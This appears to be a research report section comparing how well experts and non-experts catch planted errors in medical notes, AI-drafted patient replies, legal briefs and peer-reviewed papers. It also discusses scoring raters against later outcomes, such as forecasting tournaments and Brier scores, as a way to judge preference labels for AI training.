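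The result was different for a more serious problem, in which trial investigators had switched the main outcome they originally said they would measure. The early-career researchers caught 61% of these switches and usual peer review caught 11%, but their false alarm rates were 23% and 2%, respectively. These rates give d′ values of about 1.0 and 0.8, so most of the 50-point gap in detection came from the early-career researchers' greater readiness to flag a problem.

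The early-career researchers were also told to work through a checklist, while the usual reviewers could comment on whatever they thought important, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of experience. But it suggests that a novice who knows exactly what to look for can find many faults that an expert doesn't mention.

### How planted errors differ from natural ones

Planted errors may be easier to see than natural ones. If a tester changes the description of how a trial assigned its patients, other parts of the paper may still fit the original description, and a careful reader can notice the inconsistency. An author who misunderstands randomisation will probably describe the whole trial consistently with that misunderstanding. But a tester may also plant an error by deleting a sentence, and omissions are easy to overlook. A second person could help catch leftover inconsistencies by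 reading the whole paper.

Planted errors are also unusually frequent. Each BMJ paper had fourteen, and Schroter and colleagues acknowledge that the journal wouldn't normally send reviewers papers of such poor quality. Having so many errors makes it harder for a reviewer to list them all but much easier to reach the right verdict. If a reviewer has an independent 30% chance of noticing each of nine major errors, the chance of noticing at least one is 96%, compared with 30% for a paper with only one major error.

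Schroter and colleagues told reviewers that the papers were part of a study, which may have made some more vigilant and others less willing to make an effort. Reviewers' expectations of the research itself can also change what they find. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises an experiment by Emerson and colleagues in which 210 reviewers each received one of two versions of a trial report. The versions differed only in whether the main finding was positive or showed no difference between treatments. Reviewers found more errors in the no-difference version, gave its methods lower scores and were less likely to recommend publishing it. A rater who likes an answer's conclusion may likewise check its reasoning less closely.

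The BMJ reviewers caught about 30% of the major planted errors, while Cole's participants caught only 5% of the natural ones. These rates don't show that natural errors are several times harder to find, because Cole's participants typically spent 20 minutes on the task and were looking for numerical contradictions rather than flaws in the design. A fair comparison would give the same reviewers planted and natural errors of the same type, with the same amount of time.

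### From noticing errors to choosing an answer

A preference label records only which answer the rater preferred, so its accuracy depends on how many errors the answers contain as well as how many the rater notices. Suppose one answer is sound and the other is flawed, and that an expert notices each error 50% of the time and a non-expert 30%. Neither reports errors that aren't there, and a rater who notices nothing chooses at random.

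| Errors in the flawed answer | Expert labels correctly | Non-expert labels correctly | Expert advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 65% | 10 points |
| 3 | 94% | 83% | 11 points |
| 9 | 99.9% | 98% | 2 points |

With nine errors, the non-expert misses most of them and still chooses correctly almost every time. A test with as many errors per answer as the BMJ papers could therefore make expert labels seem not worth the money, even if experts were much better at finding the single mistake in an otherwise good answer. Capable models probably make fewer errors per answer, so the tester should plant about as many as the developer's own models make.

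The results are worse when both answers contain errors. Suppose answer A has three trivial mistakes and answer B has one that could kill someone. The non-expert knows how serious each kind of mistake is, but has only a 30% chance of noticing any particular one. If they notice the dangerous mistake, they choose A. If they miss it, they choose B whenever they have noticed at least one of A's trivial mistakes, and otherwise they toss a coin. They choose correctly only 42% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin for every pair. The expert, who notices half of all mistakes, chooses correctly 53% of the time. Both raters would choose correctly more often if they ignored the trivial mistakes.

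Verdicts can also differ between groups of reviewers who find about the same number of errors. In Godlee's experiment, reviewers who didn't know the authors' names found about as many weaknesses as those who did, but their odds of recommending rejection were about half as high. The plausible range for this odds ratio was wide, from 0.3 to 1.0. If the estimate is right and 60% of the reviewers who knew the names recommended rejection, about 43% of the others would have done so. A tester who looked only at the verdicts might conclude that one group had found more errors.

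Recording the errors behind each label would let raters combine what they know. If three raters each have an independent 30% chance of noticing a decisive error, at least one of them notices it 66% of the time, but two or more do so only 22% of the time, so a majority vote can easily miss the error. If a rater who finds the error writes it down, the others can read the note and check it before choosing.

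## Planted errors in medical and legal work

The journal reviewers were mostly checking research methods. A doctor or lawyer who rates a chatbot's answers has to notice other kinds of errors, such as a wrong diagnosis, an outdated guideline or a court case that doesn't exist. Researchers have planted errors like these in clinical notes, replies to patients and legal briefs. The medical studies tested doctors directly, but there is much less evidence about lawyers.

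### Errors in clinical notes

*MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2025) describes 3,848 short clinical texts. Slightly more than half contain exactly one error, and the rest contain none. The error may be in the diagnosis, the next step in the patient's care, the drug, some other treatment, or the organism named as the cause of an infection.

Most of the texts began as questions from medical board exams. Annotators with medical backgrounds wrote a wrong answer option into the patient's story to make a flawed version, and the correct option to make a sound one. In one case, a 23-year-old man collapses while pitching in a baseball game. The flawed version gives the diagnosis as aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, but the correct answer is hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle.

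The other 488 texts were real notes from University of Washington hospitals. Medical students altered half of them by replacing a term with a similar but wrong one. Each planted error had to contradict at least two other parts of the note.

The test has three tasks: decide whether a note contains an error, identify the sentence that contains it, and correct that sentence. Two doctors worked on 569 of the 925 notes in the test set. The 2024 models worked on all 925.

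| | Error or no error | Right sentence | Correction score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor 1 | 79.6% | 65.9% | 0.45 |
| Doctor 2 | 71.6% | 66.8% | 0.71 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 65.6% | 0.28 |
| o1-mini | 69.1% | 59.7% | 0.62 |
| o1-preview | 67.5% | 61.4% | 0.70 |

The correction score mostly measures how closely the wording matches a reference sentence, so it's a poor guide to medical accuracy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best of the models at detecting errors but had the lowest correction score among them, partly because it often added long explanations. Doctor 1 also wrote longer corrections than doctor 2.

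The two doctors did well on different parts of the set:

| | Exam-based notes: error or no error | Exam-based notes: right sentence | Hospital notes: error or no error | Hospital notes: right sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor 1 | 81.3% | 76.7% | 76.0% | 41.8% |
| Doctor 2 | 68.9% | 64.6% | 77.2% | 71.3% |

If half of the hospital notes were flawed, Doctor 1's drop from 76.0% to 41.8% means that in about two thirds of the flawed notes, this doctor correctly reported an error but blamed the wrong sentence. Since each planted error contradicted other parts of the note, the doctor may have noticed the contradiction but picked the wrong sentence as the error. The doctor may also have objected to something unrelated. Neither a yes-or-no verdict nor a preference label would show that the doctor had blamed the wrong sentence.

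Ben Abacha and colleagues conclude that the doctors outperformed the models. The doctors were more accurate, but the models also differed in how readily they flagged a note. Combining the results for each type of error gives approximate detection and false alarm rates. Doctor 1 flagged about 81% of the flawed notes and 22% of the sound ones, and doctor 2 flagged 71% and 28%, assuming that the doctors' notes contained the same share of errors as the full test set. OpenAI's o1-preview flagged 95% of the flawed notes and 62% of the sound ones. d′ measures how well a rater tells flawed notes from sound ones, and it is about 1.7 for doctor 1, 1.1 for doctor 2 and 1.4 for o1-preview. The model was therefore probably better than doctor 2 at telling the notes apart, and lost accuracy because it raised so many false alarms.

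### What two doctors can establish

Two doctors are enough to show that a doctor can get about 80% of the verdicts right, but that not every doctor will.

Two doctors' scores are too few to show how well doctors in general would do. The 8-point gap between them is much larger than the gap between doctor 2 and the best model. A standard 95% range for the average doctor's score, calculated from these two, would run from about 25% to well over 100%. The doctors' overall scores also imply slightly different mixes of exam-based and hospital notes, so they didn't label exactly the same notes.

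Like the BMJ trials, the study had no non-expert group, so it can't measure an expert advantage.

Later work has weakened the comparison between doctors and models. Myles, Schrempf and Harris-Birtill (2026), in *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes*, gave the test to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025. With the original instructions, it was right on 66.9% of the notes. They then used an automatic method in which a model rewrites the instructions based on mistakes made on a separate set of labelled notes. This raised GPT-5's accuracy to 78.5%, just below doctor 1 and well above doctor 2.

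On the exam-based notes, GPT-5 reached 81.6%, about level with doctor 1. On the hospital notes it reached 72.9%, below both doctors. The method had learned only from exam-based notes, so its instructions may have suited that style better. New instructions raised a model's score by almost 12 points and might help doctors too, so a fair comparison would also let doctors practise on the same labelled notes and see the answers.

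### Doctors checking replies to patients

The doctors in MEDEC knew that their job was to find errors, whereas those in a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues had the more ordinary task of preparing messages to send. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area each reviewed 18 patient messages with AI-generated draft replies, which they could edit before "sending" them.

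Four of the drafts contained serious errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists:

- a typo in the name of a medicine
- outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a child with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, whose symptoms the draft treated as a stomach bug

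At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error. On average, they missed the errors in two thirds of the flawed drafts, and only one physician caught all four. Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each flawed draft unedited. At least a fifth therefore edited each draft but left the error in, so an edit is weak evidence that someone has checked the content.

These physicians caught about a third of the errors, whereas the doctors in MEDEC flagged 71% and 81% of the flawed notes. The instructions could explain much of the gap. So could the frequency of errors, since half the notes in MEDEC were flawed but only 22% of the drafts were. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. The errors and the doctors also differed, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of any one factor.

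Physicians missed the typo about as often as the clinical errors. Catching the ketoacidosis takes medical training, but the typo mainly takes careful reading, so if lack of knowledge had been the main problem, they should have found the typo much more often than the clinical errors. Inattention or trust in the tool fits the results better. In a survey afterwards, 90% said they trusted the drafts. Four errors are too few to settle this, and the study had no nurses or laypeople for comparison.

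### Physicians who receive wrong advice

In two randomised trials, researchers planted errors in a model's advice to see whether physicians would show *automation bias*, which means accepting a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group was given sound recommendations, while the other was given recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician.

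Reviewers who didn't know which group a physician belonged to scored the diagnostic reasoning. The group with sound advice averaged 84.9%, and the group with some wrong advice averaged 73.3%. The first group's top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second. Only half of the second group's cases came with wrong advice. If these physicians matched the first group on the other half, they were right in about 62% of the cases where the model was wrong.

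The trial had no group that worked without the model, so part of the difference is the loss of good advice. Other evidence suggests that wrong advice is also harmful in itself. A review of AI in medical education, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, describes a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals in which incorrect recommendations lowered accuracy significantly below the baseline.

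*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested whether warnings could reduce automation bias. In the study, 72 physicians trained to use AI received six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which were deliberately wrong. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a traffic light and an accuracy rating for each recommendation. Three models from different developers supplied the ratings. Physicians who saw these warnings scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9.

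The warnings may have prompted physicians to use knowledge they already had. They may also have led physicians to defer to three models instead of one. If physicians deferred, their labels would partly repeat the models' opinions and would be less useful to a developer who wants independent expert labels.

Neither trial compared physicians with non-physicians. The most informative comparison by experience level comes from a study by Dratsch and colleagues, summarised in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

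| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists beat the inexperienced ones by less than 3 points when the suggestion was right and by almost 26 points when it was wrong. A tester who used only correct suggestions would have concluded that experience made little difference. Even so, the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong.

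Two smaller studies point the same way. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast-imaging simulation with 20 residents, found that senior residents were much less prone to automation bias than junior ones (odds ratio 0.09). At that ratio, if junior residents gave in to the bias half of the time, senior ones would do so about 8% of the time. The sample is small, so the true effect may be much weaker. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a model's suggested diagnoses helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and that biased suggestions removed much of that benefit. The gap between experts and others therefore seems to depend on the quality of the suggestions, narrowing when they are good and widening when they are bad.

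### Lawyers, contracts and invented cases

A comparable test of lawyers is hard to find. The closest study of contracts is *Better Call GPT, Comparing Large Language Models Against Lawyers*, by Martin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2024) at Onit, which sells legal software and so has an interest in the result. Junior lawyers and outsourced legal reviewers checked ten real procurement contracts against a list of a client's requirements. The researchers didn't plant any defects. Their answer key was the majority decision of senior lawyers on which requirements each contract failed to meet.

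| | Share of issues found | Share of reported issues in the key | Minutes per contract | Cost per contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior lawyers | 85% | 88% | 56 | $74 |
| Outsourced reviewers | 82% | 93% | 201 | $37 |

The outsourced reviewers matched the junior lawyers overall and were somewhat better at locating the relevant clauses, but they took more than three times as long. They do legal work for a living, so they are a poor stand-in for skilled non-experts, even if their results suggest that time can substitute for a law firm's training.

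The answer key is also a problem because it records what most of the senior lawyers decided, so a high score measures agreement with them rather than with ground truth. The senior lawyers agreed with one another less than either of the other groups did, while the outsourced reviewers agreed perfectly. *Better Bill GPT* (2025), which compares human reviewers of legal invoices with models, has the same limitation because it treats a separate review team's decisions as correct.

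Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, provide an independent test with planted errors, although they gave it to models and report no results for lawyers. The Princeton researchers took 1,000 excerpts from briefs that lawyers had filed in US federal appeals courts before 2022, and planted errors in half of them. They also added 300 statements by language models about what a court had decided. The planted errors were of five types:

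- a citation to a case that doesn't exist
- a real citation attached to the name of a different case
- a wrong page number
- a quotation with one or two words replaced by synonyms
- a false account of what the court decided

GPT-5 caught 58% of the errors from the excerpt alone and 84% when it could search legal databases and the web, so much of its success came from looking things up. It did worst on page numbers, at 53%, largely because many official page numbers are available only in commercial databases. A layperson with a subscription could check those more easily than a lawyer without one.

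The model also found more than ten citation typos that the lawyers had missed in their original briefs. This is limited evidence about how well people detect errors, because there is no way to tell how many the lawyers caught before filing.

Court records don't give a detection rate either. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) cites a tracker that had counted 1,345 incidents of invented citations by April 2026, involving 509 attorneys, 803 people representing themselves and 16 judges. These figures show that a law degree doesn't prevent someone from citing an invented case. Nobody has counted the invented citations that lawyers caught before filing, or how many filings each group drafted with AI, and a detection rate would require both counts.

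The lawyers presumably knew how to look up a case. According to Liu and colleagues, some told the court they had lacked time to check. In Canada, where a free database covers court judgments from across the country, one tribunal described the check as a simple search. For catching this kind of error, doing the search probably matters more than having legal training.

### Which errors call for training

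To test directly where training matters, a study would have to give experts and non-experts the same professional text with several types of planted error. None of these studies did, but their results differ enough between error types to suggest where it matters.

Finding contradictions within a text seems to depend mostly on care and time, at least when they are numerical or verbal. In the earlier test with a heart-failure paper, the time people spent predicted success slightly better than their publication record did. Many contradictions in medicine are harder to see, and a reader may need training to recognise them. A layperson reading about the baseball player, for example, can't tell that his symptoms don't fit the stated diagnosis.

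Catching a wrong fact that anyone can look up, such as an invented case or an outdated vaccination schedule, depends on deciding to check and having the right source. Training may help experts suspect such an error, but it can also make them less suspicious. A doctor who learned last year's schedule may trust it more than a layperson who looks up the current one.

Omissions are harder to catch because there's no false sentence to check. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, points out that a reader has to recognise what is absent. Someone who doesn't know the warning signs of ketoacidosis can't notice that a reply leaves them out. Training therefore seems close to necessary for catching clinical omissions, but it's clearly not sufficient, since only five of the 20 physicians caught that omission, according to Medical Economics. More encouragingly, *For the record* reports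 that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. A clinician who was present at the appointment can compare the note with what the patient said, which a rater reading a chatbot's answer can't do.

The case for training is strongest for errors of judgment, such as misreading a mammogram. The radiologists' results are the best evidence for this, though they compare people with different amounts of experience in one profession and involve images instead of text. A subtly false account of a court's decision is probably an error of judgment too, since a reader may find the decision easily and still misunderstand it.

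Errors of judgment also have the least certain answer keys. One MEDEC note describes a woman with heartburn, weakness and mild anaemia who has a test for hidden blood in her stool. According to the key, the doctor should have referred her for an endoscopy, an examination with a camera. Doctor 1 objected that she needed a follow-up for an earlier cervical biopsy, and Doctor 2 marked the note as correct. Both answers are wrong under the key, but other doctors might well accept the stool test as a reasonable step. Experts' apparent weakness on such items may partly be legitimate disagreement.

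### Two fluent answers, one harmful error

Suppose a rater compares two well-written replies to a worried parent, and one mistakes ketoacidosis for a stomach bug. Any estimate of how accurately experts label pairs like this depends greatly on which study is the better guide.

If physicians notice a third of such errors, as in the patient-message simulation, and otherwise choose at random, they label 67% of pairs correctly. For the two doctors in MEDEC, the earlier bell-curve calculation predicts 79% and 88%. Telling raters to look for harmful errors before choosing might raise their accuracy from 67% towards those figures. That instruction costs far less than hiring better doctors, and developers could use planted errors to test whether it works.

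Style can make the results much worse. Suppose the flawed reply is better written, and raters who miss the error prefer it three quarters of the time. Physicians who notice a third of the errors are then right on only 50% of pairs, and laypeople who notice none are right on 25%. The physicians' labels are therefore no better than chance, despite their 25-point advantage over laypeople.

Seeing two answers side by side may help raters catch errors, because each answer can expose the other's mistake. If one reply tells a parent to go to hospital immediately and the other recommends rest and fluids, even an inattentive rater will see that they disagree. Deciding which is right takes knowledge or a search, so comparison may help raters who miss errors through inattention while making their training matter more. The benefit probably shrinks when the answers are long and differ in dozens of harmless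 ways.

MEDEC would make it easy to test whether reviewers miss errors through inattention or lack of knowledge, because its exam scenarios already come in correct and flawed versions. A tester could show doctors and skilled non-experts some notes alone and others beside their paired version. If pairing raised the non-experts' accuracy as much as the doctors', that would suggest most of the missed errors were failures of attention. If it raised only the doctors' accuracy, lack of knowledge would be the more likely cause.

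## Judgments scored by outcomes that resolve later

According to MEDEC's answer key, the woman with heartburn and mild anaemia needed an endoscopy, but one of the two doctors accepted the stool test. Asking a third doctor would only add another opinion. Following many similar patients for a year would give better evidence about which choice leads to better outcomes.

To test raters against resolved outcomes, the tester asks them to judge something that hasn't happened yet and records each judgment with its date. The tester also writes down in advance how to settle the question: which measurement counts, who publishes it, when the deadline is and what happens in a tie. Once the outcome is known, the tester compares the judgments with it.

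The main advantage of this design is that no expert writes the answer key, so experts lose points, rather than gain them, for a mistaken belief their whole profession shares. In the earlier ulcer example, most gastroenterologists would probably have bet on antacids over antibiotics, and a trial would have proved them wrong. Raters also can't look up the answers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, makes the same point about ForecastBench, a forecasting test for language models, because a model can't have seen the answers in training if the events haven't happened.

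### Turning a preference into a forecast

Suppose a user asks how to speed up a slow program, and two answers propose different changes. "Answer A is better" is too vague to score, so the tester asks the expert how likely A's change is to produce the faster program on a fixed set of inputs. Running both versions then shows which is faster. The forecast leaves out anything this outcome doesn't measure, such as how clearly each answer explains its change.

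The usual measure of accuracy for such forecasts is the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the rater gave to A winning, and o is 1 if A wins and 0 if it loses. Lower scores are better. A rater who says 80% scores 0.04 if A wins and 0.64 if it loses. A rater who always says 50% scores 0.25 whether A wins or loses.

| Confidence in the chosen answer | Share of choices that are right | Average Brier score |
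|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 0.16 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.24 |
| 80% | 60% | 0.28 |
| 100% | 60% | 0.40 |

The last three raters choose equally well, but two of them score worse than someone who always says 50%, because the score penalises overconfidence. Raters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. An ordinary preference label records no probability. If the tester treats each label as a claim of 100% confidence, the Brier score is the share of wrong labels.

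Published scores use different scales. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes a tournament that used the original Brier score, which adds the squared errors for every possible outcome and so doubles the figures above. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* explains the newer Brier Index, on which forecasts of 50% score 50% and perfect forecasts score 100%.

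### Carrying out the ideas that experts rated

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested expert judgments of untried research ideas by having people carry the ideas out. In an earlier study, expert reviewers had scored ideas for research on language models, some written by researchers and others generated by a system that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For the follow-up, 43 researchers each carried out one idea; 19 of the ideas came from people and 24 from the system. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on the work, and each wrote a short paper. Then 58 expert reviewers, who didn't know where the ideas had come from, wrote 181 reviews of the finished projects.

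| Average score (1 to 10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Before the experiments, reviewers rated the AI ideas 1.2 points higher than the human ideas for expected effectiveness. Afterwards, they rated the human ideas 0.7 points higher. Chance could explain that final lead, but it is unlikely to explain the larger drop in the AI ideas' scores. A developer who had used the first scores as preference labels would have trained a reward model to favour the AI ideas, even though the experiments gave no sign that they worked better.

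The first scores also poorly predicted which ideas within each group would turn out better. The correlation between expected and final effectiveness was 0.17 for AI ideas and 0.02 for human ones. For excitement about AI ideas, it was −0.32. These figures are very uncertain. With 24 ideas, a measured correlation of 0.17 is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.25 to 0.54, and disagreement among reviewers makes any real correlation look weaker.

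The first scores also probably weren't all forecasts. One reviewer called an idea's prospects "pretty hard to predict" and judged it on the assumption that the experiments would succeed, so their failure wouldn't make the score wrong. It would have been fairer to ask reviewers for the probability that each method would beat the standard one.

The second scores are also opinions, so the study still relies partly on expert judgment for its ground truth. Effectiveness comes closest to a measured outcome, because reviewers had to judge whether the experiments showed an improvement over established methods. The people carrying out the ideas also changed some details. For six AI ideas, they replaced a planned human evaluation with an automatic one, but leaving those six out didn't change the conclusions.

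### Predicting which of two ideas will win

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) set a task much closer to preference labelling. Each item described a research goal and two methods, such as two ways of getting round a chatbot's safety rules. The rater judged which method did better on a set of benchmarks. The researchers took the results from published papers, and the correct answer was the method that won on more benchmarks. They required at least three benchmarks and dropped ties.

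Twenty-five experts, five for each of five topics, judged 45 pairs. About two thirds had published on their assigned topic. The experts spent an average of nine minutes on each pair and produced 222 usable labels. The majority vote of five experts was right on 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%), which is no better than a coin toss. With so few pairs, the true figure could plausibly lie between 35% and 63%.

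Wen and colleagues also chose the most accurate expert on each topic after seeing the results, and these five people were right on 60% of pairs. This isn't evidence of skill, although the researchers treat it as a ceiling for human performance. If each topic had nine pairs and five people guessed each pair by tossing a coin, the best of the five would be right about 69% of the time on average.

The experts' labels matched their own panel's majority 75% of the time. Five people tossing coins would match theirs 69% of the time, because each person's vote counts towards the majority. The experts therefore probably had little basis for choosing on most pairs, and they don't seem to have shared one strong misconception.

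The researchers trained a version of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it retrieve older papers. It was right on 64.4% of the 45 pairs, seven pairs more than the experts. If the system's mistakes were unrelated to the experts' and neither was really more accurate, a lead at least that large would still occur about 11% of the time. The system was right on 77% of the full set of 1,585 pairs, but the experts might also have done better on that set, because the study describes their 45 pairs as challenging.

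The experiments in this test were finished before the experts saw the pairs, so no one had to wait for the results. Wen and colleagues asked the experts whether they had already read about the methods and excluded three labels from people who knew both methods. Any remaining knowledge of the results should have raised the experts' scores, so it can't explain why the scores were so low.

Neither study had a non-expert group. Experts who do no better than chance can still outperform people who are systematically wrong, such as those who always choose the more complicated method. But a developer gains little from buying a panel's labels if they are right only half the time, even if non-experts would have scored worse.

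### Outcomes that nobody observes

Researchers are more likely to publish a new method if it beats the old ones, so Wen and colleagues' pairs may not represent research in general. Suppose new methods win 30% of all the comparisons researchers run but 90% of those they publish. An expert who has learned that most new ideas fail would then do badly on the published pairs, while a novice who always chose the new method would score 90%. Wen and colleagues also tested their system on 33 pairs from the unpublished projects in Si and colleagues' study, and it was right on 63.6%, but they didn't ask experts to judge those pairs.

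The problem is worse when an expert's judgment decides which option is tried. If a doctor chooses surgery and the patient recovers, nobody learns whether the patient would have recovered with physiotherapy. Comparing recovery rates doesn't solve this. If 80% of the doctor's surgery patients recover and only 60% of the physiotherapy patients do, the doctor may have chosen surgery for the healthier patients. A funder that supports only the ideas its reviewers like has the same problem, because it never learns how the rejected ideas would have turned out.

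Random assignment solves this problem. The doctor records a preference for each of 200 patients for whom both treatments are acceptable, and each patient's treatment is then chosen by coin flip. If 60 of the 100 patients who get the preferred treatment recover, and 50 of the other 100 do, following the doctor's preferences appears to raise the recovery rate by 10 points. The tester still can't tell whether the label for any particular patient was right, because nobody gets both treatments, but can estimate the average value of the labels. By the earlier approximation, reliably detecting a 10-point difference would take about 385 patients in each group.

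The same trial could measure any advantage experts have over skilled non-experts. A doctor and a skilled non-expert would each record a preference for every patient. As with pairs of answers, the tester would compare outcomes only for patients on whom the two disagreed.

Si and colleagues used random assignment for a related purpose. People who choose their own projects may pick the better ideas, and stronger researchers may pick differently from weaker ones. Si and colleagues therefore let participants choose only their topics, then randomly assigned them ideas from those topics. This prevents a systematic link between an idea's source and the ability of the person carrying it out, but chance differences can remain. The people with human ideas spent an average of 113 hours on them, compared with 94 for the AI ideas, but knew their topics slightly less well. Each idea also had only one attempt,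 so a good idea carried out badly would look like a bad one. Having several people carry out each idea would help, but would cost several times as much.

Random assignment doesn't prevent bias from outcomes that go missing later. Of the 66 people who started, 23 didn't finish. According to Si and colleagues, only one of them stopped because of the idea itself, which makes serious bias unlikely.

Forecasts can also go unscored because they depend on a condition. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, ran a pilot survey in which 8 experts and 10 skilled forecasters predicted what would follow if certain hypothetical events occurred (*Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration*, 2025). If an event never happens, there is no outcome to compare those forecasts with.

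### Political experts and well-read amateurs

Studies of political and economic forecasting have the comparison groups that the idea studies lack. In the best known, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts, according to *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014). In *Expert Political Judgment*, a summary of Tetlock's 2005 book, Collins explains that participants divided 10 points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. The project ran for almost 20 years so that Tetlock could see which outcomes occurred.

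Tetlock compared the experts with informed outsiders, whom he called dilettantes, as well as with students and simple rules. CXO Advisory, an investment research service that summarises the book chapter by chapter, reports these results:

- Experts did about as well as dilettantes, who were also sophisticated professionals.
- Experts did better than undergraduates.
- People in general only just beat random guessing. They beat or tied with some simple rules but lost badly to statistical models that used more information.
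- Experts overestimated the chances of rare events more than dilettantes did.

The dilettantes are close to what this report calls skilled non-experts. Such people scored 31 points below the experts on GPQA but tied with them in Tetlock's study. The difference makes sense if knowing a country's politics well does little to help predict what will happen there next. Experts may also find rare events easier to imagine because they know many ways those events could happen.

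Tetlock later co-led the Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015. The tournament's questions usually concerned events between a month and a year away. The project's volunteers were amateurs but not typical of the public. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Fortune telling* (2015) reports that nearly all had finished college and that they tended to be "news junkies" who enjoyed researching a story. The most accurate became known as superforecasters, and later studies have compared experts with them.

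### Experts and superforecasters on AI progress

The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, has compared experts' forecasts about technology with those of superforecasters and the public. Its 2022 tournament included 169 experts and superforecasters, and 38 of its 172 questions had resolved by mid-2025.

According to Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, experts answering in their own field were almost exactly as accurate on those 38 questions as superforecasters, who are amateurs with a record of accurate forecasting. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart. Educated members of the public were clearly less accurate than the experts, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them at about the 3rd percentile.

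Two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend, did at least as well as the individual experts and superforecasters. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that changed slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still didn't beat extending the trend.

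Experts and superforecasters tied overall, but which group was more accurate varied by subject. Four of the questions were about AI systems' results on three benchmarks and in the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, experts had given the actual outcomes a probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. If each were a yes-or-no question, these forecasts would have Brier scores of about 0.57 and 0.82, both far worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. The experts were less wrong on these questions, while the superforecasters were less wrong on climate technology.

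| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of green hydrogen in 2024, per kg | $3.50 | $4.50 | | $7.50 |
| CO₂ captured from the air in 2024, million tonnes | 0.60 | 0.32 | | 0.01 |
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026, hours | 3.4 | 3.5 | 3.0 | Open (3.1 by May 2026) |
| Year an AI model reaches an 8-hour horizon | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 | Open |
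| Year most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050 | 2047 | | Open |

On all of these resolved questions, the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did, so their forecasts were better where progress was fast and worse where it was slow. The experts' better AI forecasts may therefore not be due to their knowledge of AI, since general optimism about technology would have produced the same pattern.

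The open questions come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May 2026. A time horizon is the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes 80% of the time. Three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours, already above the public's median forecast for the end of the year. The experts' and superforecasters' forecasts could still prove correct, but they are so similar that the result is little help in judging which group is better.

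The last question in the table lacks the main benefit of waiting for an outcome, because experts will still largely determine the answer. The question is when more than half of the institute's panel will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The survey defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at a reasonable cost. The panel consists largely of experts, so an expert could score well by predicting colleagues' opinions, even if those opinions were wrong.

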